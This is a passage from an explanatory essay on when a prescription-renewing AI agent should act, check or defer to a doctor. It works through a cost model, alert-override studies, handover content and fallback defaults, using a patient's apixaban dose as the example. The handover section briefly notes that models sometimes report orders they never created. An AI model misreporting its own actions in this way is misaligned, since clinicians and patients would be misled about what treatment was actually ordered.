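checking first = *C* + *p*(1 − *s*)*H* + *psD*

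The last formula adds the cost of the check, the harm from errors it misses, and the cost of deferring the cases it catches. The results below use the invented values *p* = 0.02, *H* = 1,000, *D* = 10 and *C* = 5.

| Choice | Check catches 80% of errors | Check catches 50% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Act without checking | 20 | 20 |
| Defer | 10 | 10 |
| Check first | 5 + 4 + 0.16 = about 9.2 | 5 + 10 + 0.1 = 15.1 |

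Checking first is slightly better than deferring if the check catches 80% of errors, equally good at about 76%, and much worse at 50%. False alarms also reduce the advantage, because each one sends a sound order to the doctor. A check that catches 80% of errors would lose its advantage if it flagged more than about 9% of sound orders.

The comparison between acting and deferring goes back to C. K. Chow, whose 1957 and 1970 papers analyzed when a machine that reads printed characters should reject a character instead of guessing. If a correct answer carries no loss, Chow's rule is to reject when the chance of error is greater than the loss from rejecting divided by the loss from an error. Here that ratio is *D*/*H*, or 1%. The abstention tests that Yang and Wu discuss use the same idea, with a model answering fewer cases to make fewer errors.

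With these numbers, and a check that catches 80% of errors, the agent should act if *p* is below about 0.6%, check if it is between 0.6% and 2.4%, and defer if it is higher. The staleness estimate converts these thresholds into ages. If apixaban doses change every five years and two-thirds of changes are dangerous, the agent could renew a dose confirmed in the past 17 days, check one up to about 67 days old, and defer anything older. Mrs. Lind's order is 55 days old, so the agent should check it.

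A clinic shouldn't adopt these cutoffs, because every number behind them except the age of the order is invented. Harm and delay are also hard to measure on one scale. The calculation is more useful for finding which assumptions matter. For example, if the harm were 500 instead of 1,000, acting and deferring would be equally good choices.

The result depends most on the assumption that the doctor corrects every error. If the doctor missed half of them, the expected loss from deferring would be 10 + 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 20, the same as from acting without checking.

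### How doctors respond to too many warnings

Drug alerts give some idea of how often busy doctors act on a warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies, found that prescribers overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts between 2019 and 2021, even though the alerts covered only very severe interactions.

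An override doesn't necessarily mean the doctor missed an error. Pharmacists at the teaching hospital recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Nearly half of the alerts there came from one combination, a heparin prescribed with a newer blood thinner of the same general type as apixaban. The false alarms occurred partly because the software looked for combinations over too long a period.

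Doctors may also override an alert because they plan to look into it. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), users overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 650 of these cases, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk with the patient, though some may not have done so.

Frequent false alarms can make overriding alerts a habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that clinicians may then overlook alerts that could have prevented harm. An agent that referred every renewal to the doctor would create the same conditions. If 2% of renewals contain a dangerous error, the doctor would have to find an average of two errors in every 100 referrals. If the agent first ran a check that catches 80% of these errors, it would refer an average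 of 1.6 renewals per 100, all with real errors, and miss 0.4. The doctor could more easily take this shorter list seriously, which is an advantage of checking first that the formula leaves out.

Making warnings harder to ignore also works to some extent. The Shanghai program flagged 123,914 prescriptions in 2024 at three levels. Doctors could ignore a reminder, had to revise the prescription or give a reason after a warning, and had to revise it after a mandatory alert. Tang and colleagues found that 0.99% of reminders, 54.2% of warnings and 96.91% of mandatory alerts stopped the prescription. The levels covered different kinds of problems, with most dose errors set as warnings, so the differences don't come from the level alone.

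Forcing doctors to comply with an alert can hurt patients when the alert is wrong or the drug is urgent. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) cites an alert that came close to blocking orders outright and caused clinically important delays in treatment. A clinic should block only orders that are clearly more dangerous to send than to delay.

### What a handover must contain

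A doctor who receives only "unable to renew apixaban" has to repeat the agent's work. A useful handover might read:

> Which dose of apixaban should Mrs. Lind (82, atrial fibrillation) take? I need a decision by noon on March 9 because her tablets run out that evening. The clinic's January 12 order is for 5 mg twice a day. On March 8, she said that a cardiologist had halved the dose on March 3. The cardiologist's letter is not in the record, and nobody answered the office phone at 4:15 p.m. on March 8. Her latest kidney result is normal, but the record has no weight for her since last year. No order has gone to the pharmacy.

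The message opens with the question and the deadline. It gives a source and date for each dose, because copying a list without them made old entries look new in the Norwegian hospital. It also lists what is missing and what the agent has already tried, so the doctor doesn't unknowingly repeat a call to the same office. Finally, it includes a statement that no order exists yet, which the software should take from the record system because models sometimes report orders they never created.

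The agent could add a recommended dose, but the doctor might accept it too readily. If the handover still shows both doses and their sources, the doctor can at least check the recommendation. Nobody appears to have tested what an agent's handover should contain to improve decisions, so a clinic should try its format on past cases before relying on it.

### Who must receive it

The handover has to go to a named person who is on duty and allowed to change the prescription. At the Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh and colleagues found that one alert prompted physicians to verify a patient's home medications before the pharmacists had finished their part, and a similar alert appeared by accident when an outpatient clinician opened the record. In the blood pressure study, some doctors commented that the decision belonged to another physician. For Mrs. Lind, the cardiologist is the best person to confirm the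 dose, but the clinic's doctor on duty should remain responsible until the cardiologist accepts the question.

The message also has to appear in the system where that person works. *A Pilot Study of Integrated Digital Tools at a School-Based Health Center* (2025) describes a tool that sent alerts by email, outside the clinic's main record system. Staff usually read the responses at the end of the day, after the patients had left. An agent should therefore require the recipient to accept the handover, and treat the message as undelivered until someone accepts it.

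### If nobody replies

In Shanghai, when a doctor gave a reason for keeping a prescription after a warning, the program sent the prescription to a pharmacist if one was online. If the pharmacist didn't respond within 30 seconds, the program issued it. Tang and colleagues counted 295 such time-outs in 1,384 reviews (21%). Treating silence as approval is easier to defend there than it would be for an agent, because a doctor had already seen the warning and decided to go ahead, whereas no clinician would have made the agent's decision.

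The deadline should depend on when the patient could come to harm, not on how long the software is set to wait. If Mrs. Lind's tablets run out on the evening of March 9, the agent should contact a second named person while there is still time to get her more. A report of black stools means she may be bleeding, so the agent should direct her to urgent care immediately and alert the doctor on duty.

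If the second person doesn't reply either, the agent needs a default that a clinician has approved in advance for that drug. Refusing to act is a good default for a new prescription that can wait, such as ibuprofen for sore knees, but not for a drug like the veteran's prednisone, where a few days at the last confirmed dose is very likely safer than none.

Apixaban is harder, because going without it and taking the old dose could both harm her. The agent shouldn't choose between the two doses. It could send the case to an on-call doctor, or to a pharmacist legally allowed to give an emergency supply, and tell Mrs. Lind whom to call before she misses a dose.

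Any supply given by default should be short. A three-day supply gives the doctor time to answer, and if the dose is wrong, the patient gets a thirtieth of the exposure from a 90-day renewal. The agent should also mark the new order as provisional and link it to the January order it came from, so that the next reader doesn't mistake 5 mg for a newly confirmed dose.
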